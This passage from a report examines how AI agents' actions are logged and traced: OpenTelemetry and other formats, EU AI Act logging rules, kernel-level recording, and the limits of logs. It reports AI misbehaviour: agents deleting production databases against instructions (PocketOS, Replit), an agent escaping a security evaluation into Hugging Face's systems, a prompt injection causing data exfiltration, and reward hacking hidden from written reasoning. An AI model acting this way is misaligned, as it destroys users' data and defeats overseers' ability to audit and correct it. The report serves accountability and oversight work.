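The same attribute name can refer to different measurements. Holloran describes how token counts recorded under the same name can be very different, even though they should be among the easiest attributes to compare, since they are whole numbers and providers use them for billing.

The difference comes from caching. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse some of its previous work and charge less for that part. OpenAI includes the cached tokens in its count of input tokens, but Anthropic reports them separately. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens with 9,000 already in the cache, OpenAI would report 10,000 input tokens and Anthropic would report 1,000.

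Under OpenTelemetry's definition, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should include cached tokens, so the correct value is 10,000 for both providers. But instrumentation that simply copies each provider's figure would record 1,000 for Anthropic. An automatic format check would not detect the error, because the value would have the right name and type. A cost report based on it would understate the cost of the Anthropic call.

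Claude Code's records use a similar name, `input_tokens`, for a count that Anthropic's documentation defines as excluding tokens the model read from or wrote to the cache. An analyst who combined these records with traces that follow the conventions would first have to add the cached tokens to this count.

Token counts are easy to correct because Anthropic reports all the parts, and the instrumentation only has to add them. Other attributes have no such formula. One in the registry records the score that an evaluator, such as another model, gives an agent's response. According to OpenTelemetry, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. The conventions therefore include a text label beside the score, but evaluators can use different labels.

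Even the provider's name may be wrong. Many companies offer models through an interface designed to match OpenAI's, so a library that recognises the interface may record `openai` for a request that went to another provider. The OpenTelemetry conventions call only for a name based on the best information available to the instrumentation, and list the model's name and the server's address as further clues.

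An operator could check recorded token counts against the provider's bill, much as technicians check a recorded aileron position. But the contents of `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` have no common definition to check them against.

### Who uses the conventions

Major companies support the conventions even though they are unfinished. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic began offering trace export from its developer platform as a public beta. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), the traces follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and cover each agent turn, model call and tool use, with their duration, token counts and identifiers. The announcement lists 12 products that can receive the traces, including Datadog, Honeycomb and Grafana Cloud. Anthropic added Databricks' MLflow in early November, according to *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude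 traces* (Daws, 2026).

Anthropic recommends reviewing an agent's traces before giving it more access. Duration and token counts would help an operator find slow or expensive runs, but the operator would also need the content of the agent's commands to judge whether to trust it with a shell.

According to Honeycomb, traces from Anthropic's developer platform already use the conventions, but Claude Code adopts them only in part. Claude Code uses standard attributes for the tool's name and the call's identifier, but its span names begin with `claude_code`, and it does not record token usage under the standard names. Honeycomb's customers can write rules that convert these records when they arrive.

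The defaults for content differ too. Claude Code hides prompts and tool details unless someone switches them on. According to Anthropic, its add-in for Microsoft Office includes prompt text, tool inputs and tool outputs in every trace it sends to a customer's own collector. An investigator who knew only that a company used Anthropic's OpenTelemetry export could not tell whether the company's records contained any commands.

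Other software also supports the conventions. Vercel's *@ai-sdk/otel@1.0.0*, the release notes for a telemetry package in a popular kit for building AI applications, lists an integration for them. Greptime names Datadog as one of the first commercial monitoring products to support version 1.37 and later.

Each framework for building agents still needs its own instrumentation. Someone has to work out where in the framework's code to create spans, match its operations to the conventions, test the result and update it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with software checking the spans they produce and engineers reviewing the code.

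A company that receives traces can also require more than the conventions do. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a product that displays transcripts of agents' work, requires the arguments and result on every tool span and a conversation identifier on every span. Customers who meet these requirements will have the text of their agents' commands when something goes wrong. Redpanda can require the arguments without defining what they contain, as regulators did when they required cockpit sound to be recorded.

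## What other log formats and laws fix in advance

OpenTelemetry's conventions give every tool call the same few fields and leave the arguments open. Three other agent log formats and the EU's AI Act differ from these conventions mainly in which fields they fix, where they put the open content, and who may add a new kind of action.

### Fixed fields in three log formats

Arize, a vendor of monitoring tools, maintains OpenInference, an alternative set of semantic conventions that also uses OpenTelemetry's spans. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* describes it as stable, unlike OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. Every span has one of twelve kinds: `LLM`, `TOOL`, `AGENT`, `CHAIN`, `RETRIEVER`, `EMBEDDING`, `RERANKER`, `GUARDRAIL`, `EVALUATOR`, `PROMPT`, `DECISION` or `UNKNOWN`. According to *TOOL Spans*, a reference page for the format, the kind is the only attribute a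 tool call's span must have. The tool's name is only recommended.

PROV-AGENT (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) records provenance, meaning how the data and steps in a piece of work depend on one another. It extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard with three basic classes: entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents (people or programs responsible for activities). PROV-AGENT adds narrower classes for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. PROV's fixed relations, such as "used" and "was generated by", link the recorded items into a graph.

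Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the consequences of possible decisions, a program scores them, and an AI agent chooses one. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can follow the graph back to the prompt and response behind it, or forward to the later layers it affected. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the researchers demonstrated these searches on an imitation of the planned workflow.

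The Agent Audit Trail fixes much more. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, requires 12 fields in every record:

- identifiers for the record, the session and the agent, and the agent's version
- the time
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- a trust level, which shows how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity
- the previous record's identifier and hash
- a phase, which shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action

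The format has seven types of action, each with its own required details:

| Action type | When it applies | Required details |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_call` | The agent calls a tool | Tool name; hash of the arguments |
| `tool_response` | The tool replies | Tool name; hash of the response; identifier of the call |
| `decision` | The agent makes a decision on its own | Category of decision |
| `delegation` | The agent gives work to another agent | The other agent's identifier and trust level; hash of the task |
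| `escalation` | The agent refers a matter to a person or a higher authority | Reason; recipient |
| `error` | Something goes wrong | Code; message; category; whether the agent can continue |
| `lifecycle` | The agent starts, stops, pauses or changes its settings | Kind of event |

Like OpenTelemetry's operations and OpenInference's kinds, these types describe steps in the agent's work, not its effects.

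The Agent Audit Trail is an Internet-Draft, not an official standard. Anyone may submit such a working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the first version of Sharif's draft lists it as an individual document, outside the streams that lead to formal publication. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF has no agreed format for these records. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting about forming a working group, lists a data model for records as work still required.

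### Where the commands and results go

OpenInference puts content in two attributes, `input.value` and `output.value`, which are available on every kind of span. According to Arize, automatic instrumentation fills them in, whereas OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default. An investigator is therefore more likely to find an agent's commands in an OpenInference trace, but anyone else with access to the trace can also read the content it holds. In one sample from *TOOL Spans*, a tool called `sql_query` looks up a customer in a database, and the span includes the customer's name and email address.

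PROV-AGENT puts domain-specific content in a class called `DomainData`, which for the printer includes sensor data, scores and the agent's decisions. Souza and colleagues rely on tools having well-defined inputs and outputs. That suits a tool that compares scores, but a shell's input is well defined only in that it is always text.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and requires hashes instead, mainly to protect personal data. An operator may keep the originals in a separate system, but the format does not require this.

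An OpenInference trace of the agent that deleted a company's only backup would normally include the command `bash cleanup.sh`. A PROV-AGENT graph could also link the command to the prompt and the model's response. The Agent Audit Trail would show a call to `shell`, a hash and the outcome `success`. An investigator could not read the command from that log, but could check a suspected command by hashing it and comparing the result with the logged hash.

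None of these formats would list the 31 deleted files, because `find` produced no output. The W3C standard has a relation for an activity that destroys an entity, but someone would have to write software that detected each deletion and added it to the graph.

### Actions outside the list

OpenInference's `UNKNOWN` kind lets a developer record an action that fits no other kind, along with its input and output. Arize controls the official list, which has grown from the eleven kinds on an earlier page, *OpenInference Span Kinds*, to twelve. Without waiting for an official addition, a library that records voice agents already produces spans of two further kinds, `AUDIO` and `USER`, which Arize's own product can display. When that product receives an OpenTelemetry span with an unfamiliar operation name, it leaves the kind blank.

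Anyone can extend PROV-AGENT by defining a narrower version of an existing class. A hospital, for example, could define "prescription" as a kind of tool execution. Software not written for the new class could still treat each prescription as an activity and trace what it used and produced. The EU's trading rules handle new order types similarly. The drawback is that two hospitals might define different classes for the same act, and a search for one would miss the other.

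The Agent Audit Trail has no equivalent of `UNKNOWN`. Sharif proposes that the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which maintains the internet's official lists of names and numbers, keep a registry of action types. Anyone who wanted to add a type would first have to publish a specification for it. Until then, a developer would have to fit a new kind of action into one of the seven existing types.

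This is usually possible because `tool_call`, like OpenTelemetry's `execute_tool`, covers every use of a tool. The list is complete largely because its entries are so broad. Developers can still invent categories for `decision` entries, because Sharif requires a category but gives only examples, such as "approve" and "classify".

Even the draft's own deletion procedure uses a value missing from its lists. When an operator erases a record to comply with privacy law, the format calls for a replacement record of type `lifecycle` with the event `record_deleted`. But that event is not one of the seven the format allows for `lifecycle`, so a strict checking program might reject the replacement.

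### The purposes in Article 12

The AI Act avoids this problem for most systems by not listing fields at all. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) sets out the three purposes that these logs must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially
- helping the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it after release
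- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation

The Act classifies AI as high-risk mainly by what people use it for, in fields such as employment, education and migration. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, while a coding agent that frees disk space probably would not, even though it can take a much wider range of actions.

Article 12 does not apply yet. The Act's high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July according to Cooley, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those above, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the obligations start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Sharif's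 draft appeared three weeks after the change but still gives August 2026, so its legal claims are worth checking against the Act.

Two unfinished standards turn the purposes into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard ISO/IEC 24970, says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". It therefore tells them to select events according to risk, and they must justify their criteria in the system's documentation and specify the data structures they use. The draft describes typical parts of a log entry, including a time, a source, an event code and a payload. It requires some information, such as details of errors, but its information model is only an example, and VDE notes that the draft does not impose a fixed schema.

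The companion European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, relates the international standard to Article 12 and requires ongoing reassessment of which events to log. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would help when nobody notices a loss for weeks, as could happen with the deleted backup. But the draft counts damage to property as harm only if it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, so the loss of a company's files might not qualify.

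Smith reported on 5 June, in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), that the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was out for comment. A European standards listing still shows ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. The European standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, only about six months before Article 12 applies to Annex III systems.

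### Why remote biometric identification has a list

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding wanted people in camera footage. Under Article 12(3), the logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each period of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the results

Legislators could write this list because these systems all do one kind of task. CEN's draft, following the Act, defines them as systems that identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The system might check one suspect's photograph or a stream of passers-by, but each search involves input data, a database and a possible match. Another article of the Act generally requires two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so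 verification is predictable too. Each item on the list describes part of this process, whatever algorithm the system uses.

The list is still much less exact than a flight recorder's. For example, it does not specify how accurate the times must be. One of its four items, the input data, is a payload that might contain an image of anyone. Legislators did not need to describe the image in advance because its role is always the same.

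The list is also more useful for investigating false matches than missed ones. If the system mistakes a passer-by for a suspect, the log must contain the image that caused the match. If the system misses a wanted person, there is no match, so the minimum list does not require an image. To be sure of having that image, the operator would have to store the faces of everyone who passed the camera, which would be a much greater intrusion.

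An agent could do more than these steps. If a police force gave an agent both the search system and an email account, the four items would still describe every search accurately, but they would not show whom the agent had emailed about a match.

### Naming purposes or naming fields

A rule that states what logs are for can cover actions nobody had thought of when it was written. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, then gives it a tool for emailing them. A list of fields designed for rankings would have no place for the emails. Under Article 12, the provider would have to consider whether the logs still revealed the system's risks, without waiting for a new law. In aviation, regulators took nine years to require three rudder parameters after the NTSB asked for them.

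Fields can change quickly if no regulator is involved, but older records then lack the new fields. Sharif added a mandatory field for a record's phase less than five months after the first version of the Agent Audit Trail, and no record made under that version has it.

When a law names the purposes of logging instead of the fields, the provider has to choose the fields in advance. It should know the system better than the legislator and can correct a mistake sooner, but it will tend to log events connected with risks it has already identified. If the law in 1991 had told airlines to record whatever would explain a loss of control, many might have thought the five parameters that regulators had accepted for older 737s were enough.

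The main advantage of naming fields is that software can check them. Sharif lists eight checks for a validator, such as whether every mandatory field is present, whether the times are in order and whether the hashes match. A program can run these checks without understanding what the agent was doing. No comparable program can decide whether a log is good enough to identify risks, so an inspector would have to judge that and might discover a gap only after an accident.

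Common fields also let people compare records from different companies. With the Agent Audit Trail, a regulator could count how often agents at a hundred firms tried to do something their rules prohibited, because each refusal has the outcome `denied`. Under Article 12, two firms with nearly identical recruitment agents could log different events, and each could justify its choice.

Comparisons can still go wrong when a field has more than one meaning. The outcome `success` means that the action worked if the record was written after the action, but only that the agent had permission to proceed if it was written before. An analyst who counted every `success` would include authorised actions that later failed.

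A validator also checks only the form of a record. In Sharif's sample log, the hash of the arguments for a sanctions check begins with the same digits as the hash of an empty text. It is presumably a placeholder, but a validator would accept it in a real log because the field is present and the value looks like a hash. An operator could pass every check without keeping a readable account of what the agent did.

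Some rules about fields also require knowing what an action will do. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent. The text `bash cleanup.sh` doesn't show whether the command will change anything, so a recorder would have to treat every shell command as if it might.

For agents with general-purpose tools, it makes sense to specify fields for the envelope and purposes for the payload. A common list of envelope fields would make records comparable with little effort. Specifying a purpose for the payload can at least require the provider to decide what to keep and to revise that decision. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 makes the decision easier to inspect by requiring the provider to write down its criteria and data structures. The result would be somewhat like a parameter list for a single system, but the provider would write it and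 could change it whenever the agent received a new tool.

| Format or rule | What it fixes | Where the open content sits | Who may add a new kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenInference | A span kind and the names of common attributes | `input.value` and `output.value` | Arize, for the official list; some libraries already use extra kinds |
| PROV-AGENT | Classes and the relations between them | Mainly `DomainData`, prompts and responses | Any user, by defining a narrower class |
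| Agent Audit Trail (individual draft) | 12 fields, seven action types and five outcomes | Outside the log, which holds only hashes | Anyone with a published specification, through a proposed IANA registry |
| Article 12, most high-risk systems | Three purposes | Throughout the record | The provider, which chooses the events to log |
| Article 12(3), remote biometric identification | Four items, in addition to the purposes | The input data that led to a match | EU legislators, for the minimum list |
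| ISO/IEC 24970 (final draft) | A duty to select events by risk and justify the choice, plus some required information | The payload of each entry | The provider, which must document its criteria |

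## Missing information that more recording would supply

The agent that deleted a company's only backup left a trace with no record of the deletion. Much of the missing information existed while the agent was running. The agent's software held the text of the command, and the server's operating system carried out each of the 31 deletions. The operator could have recorded both by using more storage and giving up some speed and privacy.

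### Content that never reaches the log

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave content out by default, and some of it can still be missing after recording is switched on. *The Agent Flight Recorder*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes teams that open their logs after an incident and find shortened arguments, or a crucial tool result cut to "..." because it was too long for one log line.

Truncation does the most damage late in a run, because each request to the model repeats the history so far, with the newest material at the end. Version 0.10.0 of an OpenTelemetry recording tool captured at most 262,144 bytes of a request. If each step of a run added 2,000 tokens, at about four bytes each, the request would exceed this limit at step 33. If the logger kept only the beginning of each request, the stored requests would contain no tool results from later steps. The model's replies are in the responses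 and might survive, so an investigator could see what the agent did next without seeing the tool results it had just read.

An operator can avoid the limit with a separate content store, but somebody then has to run it and keep the references to it working. A simpler precaution is to mark incomplete records. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that flags truncated messages and lost bytes, so that an investigator does not mistake a fragment for the whole.

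Records can also disappear on the way to storage. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends traces and logs every five seconds by default. If the process is killed, any unsent records are lost, which may include those of the agent's last actions. If the receiving system is unreachable, Claude Code drops the records and continues without reporting an error. Operators can easily shorten the interval and turn on error messages.

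Sometimes a whole run is missing. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of five coding agents on the same task. All five read their logging settings from the developer's own files or environment variables. An agent with logging switched off sends nothing, so it looks the same as an agent nobody used. Kovrr, which has a commercial interest in AI governance, recommends an alert when records stop arriving.

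The test also showed that documentation was an unreliable guide to what the agents exported. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent was supposed to disable export over an unencrypted connection, but it sent 407 KB, including prompts, without a warning. Under the same administrator settings, one version of Anthropic's Cowork client included prompts and another hid them. Operators therefore need to inspect the data they receive before relying on it.

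### The cost of keeping full content

Storing every model input in full is expensive because, as *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains, an agent that keeps its complete history sends it again each time. In a 200-step run that adds 2,000 tokens a step, the first input has 2,000 tokens, the next has 4,000 and the last has 400,000. The total is:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 20,100 = 40.2 million tokens

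Storing the full input at every step would take about 160 MB at four bytes per token, more than the 138 MB that 25 hours of airliner data occupy. Storing only what each step added would take 400,000 tokens, or 1.6 MB, and an investigator could rebuild every input from it. Doubling the length of the run would roughly quadruple the space needed for full inputs but only double the space needed for the additions.

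The range in real software is even wider. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured the files that eight frameworks for building agents left on disk. In one test, an agent checked the same 2 KB status file 200 times. LangGraph left an average of 323 MB and AutoGen 102 MB, while frameworks that limited the history or stored less each round left 1.4 to 36.4 MB.

The researchers replayed the same run through the seven frameworks that store anything, to separate the effect of storage from the agents' behaviour. The stored data ranged from 1.03 to 6.86 times the size of the original content.

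Storing each long block of text once and replacing the copies with references reduced the space by a factor of between 4.8 and 32.7, and all 310 files passed the restoration checks. Keeping full content therefore need not use much disk space, but sharing blocks makes deletion harder. If two customers' records refer to the same block, the operator can't erase it for one without damaging the other's record.

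Storage can still add up when nobody removes duplicate data. Yu and colleagues found that one task in a working system for preparing supply-chain quotes had left 131 MB on disk, of which only 2.6 MB was the output the user wanted. The system had accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work.

### How operators reduce their logs

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes coding agents' telemetry as expensive to store and hard to make sense of. The foundation hosts OpenTelemetry, whose Collector is a program that sits between an agent and the system that stores its records. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) uses the Collector to remove sensitive content before it leaves a company's network and to reduce volume while keeping conversations together.

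*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an AI agent that responds to cost alerts by changing how traces are sampled. The agent compares sampling methods, chooses one that balances savings against lost detail, and applies it. The cost is known when the agent chooses, but the value of a discarded trace may become clear only after an incident.

The table shows what common cuts could do to the records of the deleted backup.

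| Cut | What it discards | Possible effect on the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Sensitive text, or all content | The tool call remains, but the script is gone |
| Filtering | Kinds of entry that seem unimportant | The span for saving `cleanup.sh` disappears |
| Truncation | The end of long values | The one-line script survives, but the list of large folders may not |
| Sampling | Whole runs | Usually, nothing remains |
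| Shorter retention | Older records | Nothing remains if the company notices the loss too late |

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. This is a good reason to build better search tools but a weaker reason to delete text in advance, because different parts of the record are relevant to different failures.

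### What sampling loses

Sampling suits problems that recur. Kovrr cites Dapper, a Google tracing system described in 2010, which kept one trace in 1,024. If a fault slows thousands of requests, some of them will be in the sample. At that rate, a single destructive action has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being recorded.

Suppose an operator keeps the log of each run with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If one run wrote the cleanup script, another changed its age limit and a third executed it, the probability that the operator keeps all three logs is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. The operator keeps none of them about 73% of the time. In the remaining 27% of cases, an investigator has one or two of the logs and may not realise that other runs were involved.

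If the operator decided once whether to keep the whole group, all three runs would be kept with probability 0.1. That requires a shared identifier, which runs started by different people on different days may not have. The operator could instead wait until each run ends and keep those that reported an error. This would have missed the deleted backup, because the script finished successfully.

tianpan.co recommends recording every call to a tool that writes, sends, pays or deletes, with no sampling. For an agent with a shell, the operator would have to keep every shell command, since any of them might do one of these things.

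Keeping every run in full may take less storage than it seems. In the 200-step example, storing only the additions takes 1.6 MB per run. Storing a 10% sample of runs with duplication takes 16 MB per run, averaged over all runs, including those not kept. The operator could therefore keep every run in a tenth of the space that the sample needs.

### Effects beyond the instrumentation boundary

Even a complete log of an agent's messages and tool calls omits what happens beyond the instrumentation boundary, the point in the software where recording takes place. In the backup example, this boundary lies between the agent's software and the shell. The span contains the command `bash cleanup.sh`, but not the `find` command that deletes the files.

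An operator can record more of an agent's actions by logging them in the operating system. On Linux, the usual method is eBPF, which lets an administrator run small, restricted programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can record each time any other program opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network, even if that program's developer didn't plan for logging.

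*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to connect these events with what the model was asked to do. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model just before encryption and just after decryption, and records the activity of the agent and every program the agent starts. It matches the two by checking which program started which, whether an event followed a model response within a fraction of a second, and whether the same file name, web address or command appears in both. Another language model then searches the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

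In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file, and merged 521 events into 37.

This matching fails when the effect comes much later. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that schedules a script to run every hour. The computer's scheduler, not the agent, starts the script, and the agent may have stopped by then. Their system, AgentLoupe, attaches a label to any file the agent writes, and a program that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. In a test, they could trace a network connection made by the scheduled script back to the original request. They have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity.

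In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared recording in the kernel with application-level tracing. An agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated monitoring program later read it. Langfuse, a tool that traces instrumented applications, recorded the agent's own steps but not the later read. The Agent-Warden system reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs. Because the researchers had scripted the chain in advance, the result shows that the system is reliable in a known case but does not show that it would catch every unexpected one.

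| System | Timing test | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Claude Code on three programming tasks, three runs each | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | Claude Code on three programming tasks, five runs each | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | A synthetic cycle of file and program operations on two computers, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |

The percentages come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight's time overhead on their own tasks and found it was 1.7% to 4.5%. A slowdown of a few percent would be acceptable for most agents.

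None of the three papers names file deletion among the operations it records. Agent-Warden's six operations are starting a program, creating a process, ending a process, reading, writing and renaming. Its log could show that the agent wrote `cleanup.sh` and that `bash` read it, but not the 31 deletions. A developer could also record the system calls that delete files.

OpenTelemetry (2026) announced the first stable version of its own eBPF tool on 30 October. According to OpenTelemetry, the tool records network requests, database queries, model calls and MCP traffic without changes to an application's code. Its feature list does not include local file operations, so it would not have recorded the deletions either. It also runs only on Linux, so recording the agent that deleted 48,000 files through mishandled Windows junctions would have required a different tool.

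The larger drawback of these tools may be the access they require. OpenTelemetry's tool needs administrator rights or a set of special permissions, and a recorder that reads messages before encryption can collect any passwords in them. An attacker could gain more by taking over the recorder than by taking over the agent.

### Comparing files before and after a run

An operator can also record the state of the files before and after a run and compare the two records. In the case of the deleted backup, the first record would contain 31 files missing from the second, including the database backup. The comparison works whether the agent deleted the files with `rm`, `find` or a program of its own.

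Yu and colleagues used this method to measure what each framework left behind. They gave every run a new workspace and home folder, and compared lists of the files there at the start and end. This also showed that the InfiAgent framework had failed ten tasks that required an output file, which couldn't be seen from its answers. It answered every question correctly but saved the files in its own storage area instead of the shared workspace.

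The time and disk space needed depend on how much the operator wants to know. A list of names, sizes and modification times is quick to make but can miss a change that leaves all three the same. Hashing every file would reveal the change, but reading a 10 TB disk at 500 MB a second would take more than five hours. Some file systems can save a snapshot almost instantly by keeping the old version of anything that later changes. A snapshot would have let the company recover its backup, but it would also have kept the deleted files on the disk, so the agent would not have freed any space until someone deleted the snapshot.

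The same approach works for databases and code. An operator can compare a table's rows before and after a run, and version-control software such as Git already stores successive versions of a project. On a busy system, though, a comparison shows everyone else's changes along with the agent's. Yu and colleagues avoided this by isolating each run, which is difficult when the agent must work on a live server.

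Comparing two readings also misses anything that exists only between them. Kovrr reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a security evaluation and operated inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The agent carried out around 17,600 actions and kept its working state in memory instead of on disk, so comparing files would have revealed little of that state.

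### Effects on other companies' systems

A recorder on the agent's machine can capture a request to a cloud service, but not necessarily what the service did with it. The service may have its own audit log. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, records administrative actions in a customer's cloud account, including whether Amazon's systems authorised them. Because Amazon writes the log, an agent cannot leave out an action by not reporting it.

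Combining the two records has its own difficulties. Kovrr notes that CloudTrail records access to individual stored files only if the customer turns this on and pays for each event. The records can be compared only for the period they both cover, so a company that keeps agent logs for six months and cloud logs for 90 days can compare only the 90 days. When several agents share one account, the cloud log may not identify which of them took an action.

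### The privacy objection to recording everything

Every remedy described so far gives the operator more data about other people. An agent that answers customers' emails reads their names, complaints and perhaps their medical details, and a full log includes all of it. Most of those customers never chose to use an agent. Anthropic advises developers to leave content recording off unless they have approval to store the data their agents handle.

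Even a log without prompts can contain secrets. Kröhling (2026), in *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It*, describes a bank that started a program with a password in its command line. Although nobody had decided to log the password, OpenTelemetry's Java software copied the whole command line onto every span, and the bank sent the spans to an outside monitoring company. Kröhling's employer, which sells tools for finding such leaks, has anonymised the case, so outsiders cannot check it, but the mechanism is plausible.

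Storing the full input at every step makes this worse. In the 200-step example, a customer's address that the agent read in the first step would appear in all 200 stored inputs. If the customer asked the company to erase the address, the company would have to find every copy. Storing each addition only once would leave one copy to protect and erase.

The objection is strongest against keeping all content indefinitely where many employees can read it, and weaker against recording only what the agent changed. A list of deleted files would have identified the lost backup without revealing any customer records, although file names can be sensitive too. An operator could keep such lists for every run and store the full content separately, encrypted and for a shorter time.

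The retention period involves a trade-off. If the company in the example discovered its loss only when the main database failed three weeks later, a store that erased content after 14 days would no longer contain the script. A list of deleted files kept for a year would still show which backup was deleted and when, but the company would have lost the agent's instructions and the command that deleted the backup.

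## What no added field would supply

Suppose the company that lost its backup had kept everything: each prompt and response, the text of the script, the names of the 31 deleted files, and the audit log of every outside service the agent used. An investigator could work out what happened on the server almost second by second. The investigator still couldn't determine from the record why the agent acted as it did, whether it was allowed to, or what it should have done first. A designer can add a field for each question, but somebody or something then has to fill it in.

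### The agent's reason

A logger could make the agent fill in a `reason` field before every tool call. For the cleanup script, the entry would probably read "Delete large old files to free disk space, as requested". That would be accurate but not explain the loss, because the agent did not plan to destroy the last copy of the customer database.

An entry could also be inaccurate, and readers would have no direct way to tell from the log. Technicians can check a flight recorder's readings against another instrument, but the model that chose the action would also write the `reason` field. That makes the field testimony, like a pilot's denial on Air India flight 171 that he had cut off the fuel. Investigators take testimony seriously but look for other evidence to confirm it.

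Google has published figures that show how a model's written reasoning can fail to match its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, taking a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a training penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they show the penalty's effect in that run and do not measure Argon.

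| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An analyst who counted hacking terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, but judging by the solutions, it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. At the end of the affected run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so written reasoning is worth keeping as evidence.

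A `reason` field might be less reliable than this. Operators would read it routinely, and a developer who rewarded acceptable-looking entries would train the model to write them, whether or not its behaviour changed.

### Whether the agent was allowed to act

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent had encountered mismatched login credentials in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It then used an API token, a kind of password for software, whose permissions were broad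 enough to allow the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. These accounts rely largely on statements by the founder, Jer Crane.

Suppose the log of that call had a `permitted` field. Software that filled it in from access rights would enter "yes", because Railway's system accepted the token. But *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. A person who filled in the field from those instructions would enter "no", and both entries would be correct.

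The designer could use separate fields for access rights and instructions. Software can fill in the access rights, but somebody has to interpret the instructions, and if the agent does it, the entry is testimony again. The PocketOS agent interpreted its instructions after the deletion, when it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. A model can write such a statement from the transcript and the user's complaint alone, so the statement is weak evidence of how the model had understood its instructions when it chose the command.

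Operators can store an agent's instructions, and in clear cases those are enough to judge whether an action was allowed. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). Few people who read the freeze order would think it allowed the deletion.

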